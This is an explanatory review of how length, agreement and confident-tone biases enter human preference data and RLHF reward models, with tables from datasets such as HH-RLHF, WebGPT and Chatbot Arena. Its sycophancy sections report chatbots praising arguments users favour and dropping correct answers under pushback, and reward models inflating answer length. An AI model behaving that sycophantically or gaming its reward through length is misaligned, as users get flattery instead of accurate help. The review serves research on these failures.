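# Rater biases toward agreement, length and confident tone in human preference data

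## How human preference data is collected and which biases are at issue

Human preference data consists of prompts, two or more answers to each, and a label for the answer that a person, called the rater, judged better. Raters may be paid workers, volunteer voters or ordinary users. Companies and researchers who build chatbots collect this data to train models, mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and to rank finished models, as on public leaderboards where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous replies.

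Several research groups have reported that raters favour answers that are longer, agree with them or sound confident. A chatbot trained on their labels can learn these biases, so it matters where the biases come from. They might come from people in general, or from the particular workers, the instructions they were given or the answers they were shown.

### Prompts, answers and labels

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, write the making of a preference dataset as a product of three probabilities:

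$$\Pr(p, r_A, r_B, y) = \Pr(p)\cdot\Pr(r_A, r_B \mid p)\cdot\Pr(y \mid r_A, r_B, p)$$

Here someone writes a prompt $p$, one or more models usually produce the two answers $r_A$ and $r_B$, and a rater chooses between them, which gives the label $y$. A rater's bias affects the last factor, the label, but the first two factors, the prompt and the answers, determine whether the bias can be detected. Movva and colleagues call the features that differ between the two answers "measurable preferences", and the features that predict the label "expressed preferences". If both answers in every pair had the same length, the labels could not show whether raters prefer longer answers.

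Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, kept only Reddit posts whose human-written summaries were 24 to 48 tokens (word pieces) long, to limit the effect of length on judged quality. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, told every model to stay within 50 words, partly for the same reason.

Answers can also differ too little. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that when a model produced four answers by independent random sampling, the usual method, the set included one expressing traditional values only 15% of the time on average. When they asked a single model for four answers that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%.

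The annotation protocol, which consists of the instructions, the interface, the sampling of answers and the response options, varies between projects. For the HH-RLHF dataset, which Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, workers typed a message to one of Anthropic's models, picked one of two replies and continued the conversation from there. Stiennon and colleagues had raters write down what they took each summary to mean before seeing the original post, then compare the two summaries on a nine-point scale. In OpenAI's *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) had raters mark individual claims for support and relevance, though most of these steps were usually optional. Each comparison took about ten minutes.

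The resulting labels are noisy. Two raters agreed 72% of the time in the summarisation project and 73% in WebGPT, compared with 50% expected from random choices. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. High agreement does not rule out bias, since two raters who both prefer long answers will agree with each other. Discarding response pairs on which raters disagree removes noise but leaves any shared bias in place.

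### From labels to a reward model

A reward model is a model, usually a language model with a modified last layer, that gives any answer a single score. The standard link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that answer A beats answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. A difference of 2 would give 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the labels by reducing a penalty. For each comparison, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. In the example, it is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. The scores therefore change most when the rater makes a choice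 to which the model gave a low probability.

Bias enters through the same arithmetic. Suppose two answers are equally good, one is longer, and raters pick the longer one 60% of the time. The score difference that fits those labels is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. A reward model that learns this pattern adds 0.41 for length alone, and the formula doesn't distinguish this from a 0.41 increase for better content. Leaderboards have the same problem. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) fits this formula to public votes, with one score per model instead of one per answer.

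In RLHF the chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtract a charge for straying from the starting model, so that the quantity to maximise is

$$R(p, r) = s(p, r) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(r \mid p)}{\pi_0(r \mid p)}$$

where $s$ is the reward model's score for answer $r$ to prompt $p$, $\pi$ is the chatbot in training, $\pi_0$ is the chatbot before RLHF, and $\beta$ sets the price of straying (0.05 in their main runs). The charge keeps the chatbot near the kind of answer on which the reward model learned to judge. Nakano and colleagues got better results from a cruder method: sample up to 64 answers and keep the one with the highest score. Either way the process selects for whatever the score rewards, and this selection can enlarge a small bias.

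Human labels no longer supply all of the reward. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) used AI feedback for harmlessness and kept human labels for helpfulness. The UltraFeedback and Nectar datasets of 2023 used GPT-4 for all ratings. In mathematics, logic and competitive programming, a program can check the answer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers who use such checks still stress human feedback for work that no program can verify, such as an engaging story. It adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data despite having the strongest models. In 2026, *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues) still offered French citizens' votes as material for preference training. Developers disclose little about their preference data, so it is hard to say how large a share of the reward human labels supply in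 2026. They probably count for most in open-ended conversation, which is also where length, agreement and tone can most easily sway a judgment.

### Three biases and the sound judgments they resemble

Length bias is a preference for the longer answer beyond what its extra content merits. How much preference the extra content merits is hard to determine. A longer summary usually covers more of the original, and Stiennon and colleagues asked raters to value both faithfulness to the post and concision, without specifying how to weigh one against the other. They call length a confounding factor because either the shorter or the longer summary may be better, depending on how much coverage a reader wants. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, note that longer answers do tend to be more helpful, so a reward model trained only on which answer won may learn to treat length as a sign of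 quality. To address this, they had raters score verbosity separately.

Agreement bias is a preference for answers that affirm the user's view, work or conduct more than is warranted. Researchers call a model that has learned this bias sycophantic. A user who is right deserves agreement, but it is harder to judge how much affirmation is warranted on questions of value and comfort. Zhang and colleagues imagine someone who writes about struggling with a loss. Some users would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. A rater who picks the affirming reply may be rewarding flattery or may know what helps.

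The effect of a bias toward agreement also depends on who wrote the prompt. In HH-RLHF, PRISM and Chatbot Arena, raters judge replies to messages they wrote themselves, so an answer that agrees with the user also agrees with the rater. In WebGPT, raters judge answers to other people's questions, so an answer can agree with the person who asked but not with the rater, or the reverse.

Confidence bias is a preference for answers that sound sure, or against answers that admit doubt, beyond what accuracy justifies. Relevant wording includes hedges such as "perhaps" or "I think", and strengtheners such as "I am sure". A confident tone is appropriate when the writer knows the answer, and repeatedly hedging a plain fact is a defect. A rater who cannot check the fact has little except tone to judge by. Bai and colleagues told workers that lying isn't helpful, and in longer instructions they urged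 suspicion of strong factual claims and praised answers that were "appropriately humble". But they did not expect workers to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work. Nakano and colleagues asked raters only whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim, because independent research would have been difficult and subjective.

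An example from Bai and colleagues shows why the biases are hard to separate. A user asks how US presidential elections work. In one reply, the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests Google. In the other, it reports the results of a supposed web search in three fluent paragraphs, but wrongly says that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs 250 of them. The true figures are 538 and 270. Anthropic's reward model scored the second reply much higher. That reply is longer and more confident, but it also explains roughly what the Electoral College is, which the first does not. A single pair cannot show which of these features raised the score. Any test of the three biases needs a measure of quality that does not come from the same raters' choices.

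### Where the main datasets came from

Most of the evidence on these biases comes from a few public datasets. Besides those already introduced, they include Stanford's Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues assembled from Reddit, and NVIDIA's HelpSteer series, which began with *HelpSteer* (2023).

| Dataset | Source | Raters and recruitment | Task | Origin of the answers |
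|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarisation feedback | Stiennon and colleagues | Contractors from Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge, with training to agree with the researchers | Say which summary better represents a Reddit post | OpenAI models, plus summaries by the posts' own authors |
| WebGPT comparisons | Nakano and colleagues | 10 contractors from Upwork and 46 from Surge AI | Judge overall usefulness, with most weight on support for claims | GPT-3 models that browse the web and cite references |
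| HH-RLHF | Bai and colleagues | US workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, plus Upwork freelancers | Pick the more helpful and honest reply (or, in a separate part, the more harmful one) | Anthropic models, mostly of 52 billion parameters |
| SHP | Stanford | Reddit users in 18 forums, with no recruitment | None: ordinary up and down votes | Comments by other Reddit users |
| PRISM | Kirk and colleagues | 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, from the survey platform Prolific | Place each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines on what is good | 21 models from several developers |
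| Chatbot Arena | Chiang and colleagues | About 90,000 unpaid website visitors by January 2024 | Vote for the better reply, with no rubric | More than 50 models, anonymous until the vote |
| Community Alignment | Zhang and colleagues | 3,603 paid workers in five countries, through a labelling platform | Pick the best of four replies | On the first turn, three replies written to reflect diverse values and one default Llama reply |
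| HelpSteer | *HelpSteer* | About 200 US workers, through Scale AI | Rate each answer on five attributes, including helpfulness and verbosity | One NVIDIA model |
| HelpSteer2 | Wang and colleagues | About 1,000 US workers, through Scale AI | The same five attributes, for two answers in sequence | Mostly NVIDIA models, with some from Mixtral and some from human writers |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Wang and colleagues | More than 6,400 people, through Scale AI and Translated | Say which answer is better and by how much, with a short reason | 17 models from several developers |

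A dataset with many labels can come mostly from a few people. Early in Anthropic's project, about 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the data, and five contractors produced about half of OpenAI's data for WebGPT. In such a dataset, a pattern that appears to hold for raters in general could be specific to a few individuals.

SHP has a different weakness, which is that its preference labels come from Reddit votes that are not independent of each other. A comment counts as preferred if it has a higher score than an earlier comment, since it had less time to collect votes. But Reddit users see the current score before they vote, and a high score attracts further votes.

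### What it means for two datasets to be independent

If ten datasets show the same bias, the strength of that evidence depends on how much the datasets have in common. Two datasets can differ in their raters, their vendor (the company that recruits and manages paid raters), their instructions, the models that wrote the answers, or their prompts. Datasets that differ in one of these respects may still be the same in others.

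Anthropic and both OpenAI projects hired through Upwork, so the same freelancer could have worked on all three. Scale AI supplied raters for the summarisation project and for every HelpSteer dataset. Prompts overlap too, since nearly all of WebGPT's questions come from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum, which is also one of SHP's 18 sources. There is a less direct link between HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2, because NVIDIA filled in the earlier turns of HelpSteer2 conversations with a model it had fine-tuned partly on HH-RLHF conversations.

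PRISM and Community Alignment gave raters the same instruction but collected data about different preferences. Movva and colleagues note that both asked raters to start conversations that touched on their values. The two datasets used different raters and sampled answers differently. The replies that raters compared in PRISM differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer, while those in Community Alignment differed in content.

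A change of vendor usually brings other changes too. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI's raters tended to give strong verdicts and Translated's raters mild ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors train raters differently, but Translated's raters also worked on multilingual prompts, which may have been easier, so the cause is unclear. Similarly, the French government's compar:IA is only a partly independent check on Chatbot Arena. It has more than 250,000 votes from its own, mostly French-speaking users, but Termignon and colleagues built its first version from Chatbot Arena's code and kept the format of two anonymous replies side by side.

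According to *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, developers often train reward models on the same few public datasets. If ten papers found a length bias in ten reward models all trained on HH-RLHF, they would together provide roughly one observation about raters, because the models learned from the same preference data.

### The strong claim

The claim under test is that these biases are part of human judgment, so no change of vendor or dataset removes them. But a bias that all people share need not appear in every dataset. Even if everyone prefers longer answers, limiting answers to 50 words would keep most of that preference out of the labels. Every existing dataset could also share a bias that is not universal among people, if the teams hired raters on the same platforms and borrowed one another's methods.

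A bias in preference data can be divided into shared bias, which is the same in every dataset, and dataset-specific bias, which varies between datasets. Averaging many datasets shrinks only the dataset-specific part. The strong claim implies that the shared part is large for length, agreement and confidence. Each bias should then keep its direction, and much of its size, when the raters, vendor, instructions, models and prompts all change. A reversal between datasets would be strong evidence against the claim. If a bias only shrank, a weaker version could still hold, in which people have the bias by default and the annotation protocol determines how much it affects the labels.

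## Length in the labels of separately collected datasets

Length bias is the easiest of the three to check across datasets, because a program can count the words in answers that raters have already compared. In most datasets, raters picked the longer answer somewhat more than half the time. That alone does not establish a bias, since the longer answer may have been better.

### The longer-answer rule

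The simplest test is to predict from length alone, assuming that the rater chose the longer answer in each pair, and count how often the prediction is right. Random labels would give 50%. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied this test to three datasets. The prediction was right for 55.7% of pairs from WebGPT and 59.6% of pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. The third dataset, RLCD, has no human labels and is discussed below.

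Noise in the labels lowers these percentages. Stiennon and colleagues tested how well length and a second rater each predicted a rater's choice between two summaries by their 1.3-billion-parameter model. Picking the longer summary matched the rater's choice 54.4% of the time, and the second rater matched it 68.6% of the time. Length's margin over the 50% expected by chance was therefore about a quarter of the second rater's. Both summaries in each pair came from the same model at the same settings. Otherwise, a better model that also wrote more would make raters appear to prefer length even if they cared only about quality.

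Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* that the longer reply was preferred in 58% of their HH-RLHF test pairs. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, compared the average lengths of preferred and rejected replies in the full HH-RLHF training set and found only a small difference.

| Dataset | Analysis | Origin of the labels | Pairs | Result |
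|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarisation, Reddit posts | Stiennon and colleagues | Paid raters | 64,832 in the whole dataset | Longer summary preferred in 54.4%, 56.9% and 55.8% of pairs, for three different models |
| OpenAI summarisation, news articles | Stiennon and colleagues | Paid raters | Not given | Longer summary preferred in 62.4% |
| WebGPT | Singhal and colleagues | Paid raters | 19,600 | Longer answer preferred in 55.7% |
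| Stack Exchange | Singhal and colleagues | Upvotes | 100,000 | Longer answer preferred in 59.6% |
| HH-RLHF, subset | Zhao and colleagues | Paid raters | About 5,000 | Longer reply preferred in 58% |
| HH-RLHF, training set | Oprea and Bâra | Paid raters | 160,800 | Preferred text longer by 16 characters, or 2.87 words, on average |
| RLCD | Singhal and colleagues | A program | 40,000 | Longer answer preferred in 63.1% |

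The figure differed more between tasks within one OpenAI project than between projects. WebGPT falls within the range for Reddit summaries, while news summaries are about six points higher. One likely reason is that news summaries varied more in length. The Reddit project had restricted summary length, so its raters saw smaller differences.

The two HH-RLHF results are compatible. The preferred reply can be longer in 58% of pairs while the average difference stays small, because many of the gaps are only a few words and longer replies sometimes lose. Oprea and Bâra give averages of 956 characters for preferred texts and 940 for rejected ones, which seem to include the earlier turns of the conversation. Both texts in a pair share those turns, so including them doesn't change the 16-character difference but makes it smaller as a percentage of the total length. Adding length as a separate input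 still raised the accuracy of their best reward model from 72% to 75%, compared with 78% for a toxicity score.

The relation reverses in the harmlessness labels of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on these labels and found a correlation of about −0.3 between an answer's length and its score. RLHF with that reward model did not lengthen answers. A refusal is short and often harmless, so the reversal probably comes from the question raters had to answer and is weak evidence about their taste for length. The training set that Oprea and Bâra measured appears to mix helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. If it does, opposite tendencies may partly cancel in their average.

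The Stack Exchange result comes closest to testing the effect of rater recruitment, since nobody hired or instructed the voters. As in SHP, though, people wrote the answers for a public forum, and a long answer may come from someone who knows more about the subject.

### Regression on the length difference

The longer-answer rule treats a gap of one word like a gap of two hundred. Regression takes the size of the gap into account. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to their comparisons, with one score for each model and one term for length:

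$$\ln\frac{\Pr(A \text{ beats } B)}{\Pr(B \text{ beats } A)} = \alpha_A - \alpha_B + \gamma \ln\frac{L_A}{L_B}$$

Here $\alpha_A$ and $\alpha_B$ are the scores of the models that wrote the two summaries, $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the summaries' lengths, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the labels follow length. If $\gamma$ were 0.5 and the models were equally good, a summary twice as long as the other would win 59% of the time. Setting the two lengths equal removes the last term and gives an estimate of how often one model would beat the other if neither had a length advantage. Public leaderboards later adopted the same method.

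With this correction, the rate at which raters preferred summaries by OpenAI's largest RLHF-trained model to human-written ones fell by about five percentage points, to roughly 65%. Length accounted for about a third of that model's lead over a same-sized model that learned only from example summaries.

Raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7, and Stiennon and colleagues estimated how much each extra 100 characters added to the score. The estimate was 0.14 points for human-written summaries, which averaged 314 characters, and 0.87 and 1.28 points for summaries from the two RLHF-trained models, which were about half as long. This suggests that raters wanted coverage, which a very short summary lacks, more than length for its own sake. However, the estimate for one other model's short summaries was only 0.3 points.

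### Why neither method can show the cause

Both methods measure an association between length and preference. This association could arise because raters are impressed by length itself, or because longer answers explain more and raters reward the explanation.

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, assume something close to the first account. Their causal diagram treats length as a confounding factor that affects the labels but is separate from what people really want. Under the second account, correcting for length also takes away credit that the answer earned. In the OpenAI result, the RLHF-trained model's biggest advantage over the others was in coverage of the original post, so some of the five points that the correction removed were probably deserved.

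In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call a feature spurious if true quality does not depend on it once the prompt and all other measured features are held fixed. Preference labels cannot show whether length fits that definition, because raters who like length and raters who like details that take up space can produce identical labels. Collecting more labels of the same kind would not distinguish them. Lamparth and colleagues also regard length as partly informative about quality, so it may not fit a simple division into spurious and relevant features.

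RLCD shows that a strong association between length and preference can appear without any rater. Researchers took instructions from Anthropic's dataset and had a language model write two answers to each. The prompt for one answer contained wording such as an instruction to be unhelpful, and the other answer was automatically labeled as preferred. The preferred answer was longer in 63.1% of pairs, a higher share than in any of the human datasets in the table. Attempts to help seem to take more words, at least for that model.

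HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 have separate scores for verbosity and helpfulness, so a researcher can compare answers of similar verbosity or train a reward model that doesn't reward verbosity. This is better than a single label that mixes the two, but the same person gives both scores, so a rater impressed by an answer's length could still score it as more helpful. And if helpful answers need more detail, holding verbosity fixed discards some of what made them helpful.

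### How reward models exaggerated a small difference

The counts above describe labels, so they do not go out of date. The training results of Singhal and colleagues are dated, since they come from 7-billion-parameter Llama models released in 2023, but they remain the most detailed account of how a slight preference for length in the labels can affect a trained model.

Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on each dataset, sampled eight answers to each prompt and measured the correlation between length and score. WebGPT's labels favoured length least, but its reward model had the highest correlation, 0.72. That model matched only 61.5% of the human labels in a test set, so it had evidently learned little besides length. The researchers also tracked individual training pairs over several passes through the data. In most pairs, the models gave the two answers nearly equal scores. When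 a model scored one answer much higher, it was usually the longer one, and most of the models' confident mistakes were on pairs where the rater had chosen the shorter answer.

They then used each reward model for RLHF. To separate length from other improvements, they sorted answers from before and after training into groups 20 tokens wide and compared scores within each group. Any gain within a group cannot come from a move to longer answers. They also ran RLHF with a reward that took no account of content:

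$$R(L) = 1 - \left|\frac{L}{L_0} - 1\right|$$

where $L$ is the answer's length and $L_0$ is a target length, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack Exchange and 120 for RLCD. As a third comparison, they took eight answers from the untrained starting model and kept the longest.

| Result from Singhal and colleagues | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
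| Average tokens before and after RLHF | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain left at equal length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate over the starting model, longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

By this estimate, length accounted for about 98% of the reward gained on WebGPT, 73% on RLCD and 47% on Stack Exchange. The WebGPT figure is less certain because few answers from before training were as long as those from after it. A second WebGPT run, with a larger penalty for diverging from the starting model, produced shorter answers, and the estimated share due to length was about 85%. The Stack Exchange figure may be too low because answers there were already close to the maximum length before training.

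The length-only reward did about as well as the learned rewards, which is a poor result for the reward models. However, the win rates come from OpenAI models imitating human judges, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these models may favour length too. Length alone can't explain the win rates, because on WebGPT the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and lost slightly more often than it won, while answers from length-only training averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for straying from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53%.

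Singhal and colleagues tested whether better-balanced labels would prevent this by discarding pairs until longer answers won and lost equally often at each size of length gap. On WebGPT, the reward model's correlation with length disappeared, but its accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62. The results were more encouraging on Stack Exchange, where RLHF with the balanced reward model produced answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than those of the starting model. The simulated judges preferred these answers to standard RLHF answers 57% of the time, so the Stack Exchange labels held usable information about quality apart from length.

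Newer models had some of the same weakness. Zhao and colleagues trained reward models on HH-RLHF from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B, both released in 2024. When raters had preferred the longer reply, each reward model scored that reply higher about 81% of the time. When raters had preferred the shorter reply, the Qwen model scored it higher 57% of the time and the Gemma model 48%. The effect of length on both models' scores was strongest below about 100 tokens and mostly levelled off after that.

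### The objection that length carries information

The main objection to calling any of this a bias is that longer answers usually contain more. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, divide the quality of an answer $z$ to an instruction $x$ into two parts:

$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x)$$

$D$, or desirability, covers properties defined as independent of length, such as correctness, consistency and freedom from abuse. $H$, or information mass, is the amount of information in the answer, estimated with conditional entropy, which measures how much the answer adds given the instruction. In this account, length affects preference because longer answers tend to have more information mass.

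To test the idea, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write several versions of its answers and judge them. Pasting the same answer three times tripled its length but added no information, and these versions lost to the originals more often than they won, so the judge was not simply rewarding length. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details also did badly. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones.

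These results are evidence against a simple preference for length, but only in GPT-4. Hu and colleagues show an example in which human judges preferred a concise answer and GPT-4 preferred a verbose one. The argument also has a gap, because information mass measures how much information an answer contains, not how much the user needed. A judge who always prefers the more detailed answer, even to a question that needs one sentence, would fit the formula and still have a length bias.

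The right length therefore depends on the prompt. According to Zhao and colleagues, the reward model in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this with a component that analyses the prompt and adjusts the reward to suit. Zhao and colleagues' own correction aims for no correlation between length and reward, though they concede that the right length varies. Some users explicitly ask for a long answer, and people often rate a thorough explanation above a brief and vague one.

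The best human evidence for the objection comes from OpenAI's work on news. Stiennon and colleagues found that raters scored the first three sentences of an article higher than the human-written summary, 6.23 to 5.54. The three sentences were about 50% longer, and adjusting for length reduced their score to 5.68, which removed about four-fifths of the gap. The researchers then read 143 of the comparisons. In 20 of them, raters had favoured the three sentences by at least three points. Thirteen of those 20 human-written summaries left out a key point, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article. The raters had good reasons for those choices, but in a regression most of the preference would have been attributed to length.

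Stiennon and colleagues compared raters' choices between summaries of Reddit posts with those of the researchers who had written the instructions. The researchers preferred the longer summary 55.5% of the time and the raters 54.4%, a difference well within the margin of error. The raters therefore showed no stronger preference for length than the researchers did, although both groups could share the same bias.

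Another of their experiments points weakly the other way. Raters edited summaries to improve them, and different raters then compared each edited version with the original without knowing which was which. They preferred the edited version 88.6% of the time when the edit had made it longer and 76.2% when it had made it shorter. Perhaps raters undervalue cuts, or perhaps the additions were bigger improvements. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher 89.2% of the time for longer edits, close to the raters' rate, but only 66.0% of the time for shorter ones, about ten points below the raters' rate.

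### How much of the effect could be legitimate

A short calculation shows how much better longer answers would have to be to explain the raw figures without any bias. Suppose that every pair has a truly better answer, and that raters make independent mistakes at the same rate whether or not that answer is the longer one. Let $p$ be the share of labels that favour the longer answer, $g$ the rate at which two raters agree, and $q$ the share of pairs in which the longer answer is truly better. Then

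$$q - \tfrac{1}{2} = \frac{p - \tfrac{1}{2}}{\sqrt{2g-1}}$$

WebGPT has $p = 0.557$ and $g = 0.73$, which gives $q \approx 0.58$. For Reddit summaries from OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, $p = 0.569$ and $g = 0.708$, so $q \approx 0.61$. Unbiased but error-prone raters would have produced these labels if the longer answer were truly better in about six pairs out of ten. That is easy to believe for summaries judged on coverage and for answers to open questions. For news summaries, the longer one would have to be better in about 71% of pairs, which is still plausible given the omissions that the researchers found.

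So the raw effect could be entirely legitimate, or it could be smaller than the true bias, and a label count isn't enough to determine which. If models had padded their answers so much that the longer one was better in only 45% of pairs, raters who still chose it 56% of the time would have a substantial bias.

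## Agreement with the user in preference labels

It takes judgment to say whether an answer agrees with the user, whereas a program can measure length by counting words. Someone has to work out what the user believes, which answer agrees with it more and, to show a bias, whether the user was right. Doing this by hand for thousands of pairs would be expensive, so the main studies used a language model and compared its judgments with choices that raters had already made.

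### Belief matching in HH-RLHF

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed that five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were sycophantic. For example, the chatbots praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and they often abandoned correct answers when the user questioned them. Because all five had learned from human feedback, the researchers then looked for a cause in the preference labels.

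They sampled 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and quality of writing. Then they fitted a logistic regression that predicts the rater's choice from those comparisons:

$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i}}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if reply A has more of feature $i$, −1 if reply B has more and 0 if they have the same amount, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that feature. In the Bayesian version they used, every weight starts close to zero and moves only as far as the labels support. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices in pairs held back for testing, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model that Anthropic trained on the same data.

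A single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by at most about six percentage points, for instance from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest when the researchers varied their settings. Raters also rewarded truthfulness, and because the weights add up, the two effects can cancel. If each were worth six points, a reply that agreed more with the user but was less truthful than its competitor would win half the time.

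The belief-matching result is weaker evidence of flattery than it may sound. It combines two features, agreement with views the user stated and agreement with views the user implied, because the regression could not separate them reliably. This gives it an advantage when it is ranked against single features. GPT-4's questions also covered the user's preferences as well as beliefs and biases. Giving meatless recipes to a vegetarian who asks for recipes matches a preference, but it isn't flattery. Since belief matching has one weight for all cases, the regression cannot show whether raters liked agreement with false beliefs as much as agreement with true ones.

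In a separate experiment, Sharma and colleagues tested whether raters prefer a correction to a reply that agrees with a user's false belief. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one. For each prompt, they paired a reply that corrects the user and explains why with a persuasive reply that agrees. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for misconceptions that Claude 2 rated as more plausible. The crowdworkers were not the users who held the belief, so a wish to be agreed with explains their mistakes only if they shared the misconception. Otherwise, they probably couldn't tell which reply was right. The test was severe because each agreeing reply was the best of 4,096 attempts according to a reward model.

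### Validation in requests for advice

Many conversations with chatbots have no factually right or wrong answer. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, studied requests for personal advice using the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of face, the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. An answer can protect the user's face by offering emotional validation, using indirect language to give advice or accepting the user's framing of the problem. GPT-4o marked each answer for these behaviours. Across 1,404 advice queries from existing preference datasets, preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than rejected ones, but the two groups did not differ in accepting the user's framing.

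Not all of those preferences came from people. PRISM supplied 946 of the queries, with human ratings, and UltraFeedback supplied 99, with ratings by GPT-4. The other 359 came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which is mainly a log of conversations, so it is less clear who or what labeled them. At least two-thirds of the queries therefore have human labels. Dropping the UltraFeedback queries, 7% of the total, would probably change the result little, but the published figure pools all three sources.

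The later version, *ELEPHANT* (2026), has 1,445 queries from the same three datasets and adds a fourth dataset, with 10,000 random pairs from HH-RLHF.

| Share of answers with the behaviour | Advice queries, preferred | Advice queries, rejected | HH-RLHF, preferred | HH-RLHF, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Indirect language | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
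| Accepting the user's framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The differences in validation and indirectness are statistically significant but small. Accepting a flawed premise is probably the most harmful of the three behaviours, and raters showed no preference for it. Cheng and colleagues note that the value of emotional validation depends on the context. The preference for indirect advice fits poorly with the claim that raters favour a confident tone. In experiments, people who talked to agreeable chatbots tended to prefer them, but these labels alone don't show that raters want more affirmation than is good for them.

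### Warranted and unwarranted agreement

To find a bias toward agreement, researchers need to separate warranted agreement from unwarranted agreement. This distinction is central to *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026). Agreement is warranted when the user's claim is valid, a preference is genuine or an experience deserves acknowledgment, and unwarranted when the response should correct, qualify or resist what the user says. In one of the study's examples, a landlord ignored black mould until the user's daughter fell ill, and the user now plans to ruin the landlord's ratings from several accounts. Sympathy is warranted, but help with the fake reviews is not.

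The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, sorted each claim into one of seven categories, including valid, invalid, contested and unverifiable. It also placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). In Community Alignment, where raters pick one answer from four, the researchers compared the chosen answer with each of the other three. Their main measure is the agreeability gap:

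$$\text{gap} = \Pr(S^{+} > S^{-}) - \Pr(S^{+} < S^{-})$$

where $S^{+}$ is the score of the preferred answer and $S^{-}$ is the score of the answer it beat. The gap was positive in all three datasets, but in Community Alignment it was close to zero.

| Dataset | Pairs | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap (points) | More agreeable answer wins, ties dropped |
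|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 18,060 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 58.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 58.9% |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52.5% |

The last column is recalculated from the published figures, excluding ties, where both answers agree with the user equally. A gap can be small because raters don't care about agreement or because ties are common, and excluding ties removes the second reason. In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable answer won 35.5 of every 60.4 untied comparisons, or 58.8%. HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena are practically identical on this measure, and the two-point difference between their gaps comes from the larger share of ties in Chatbot Arena.

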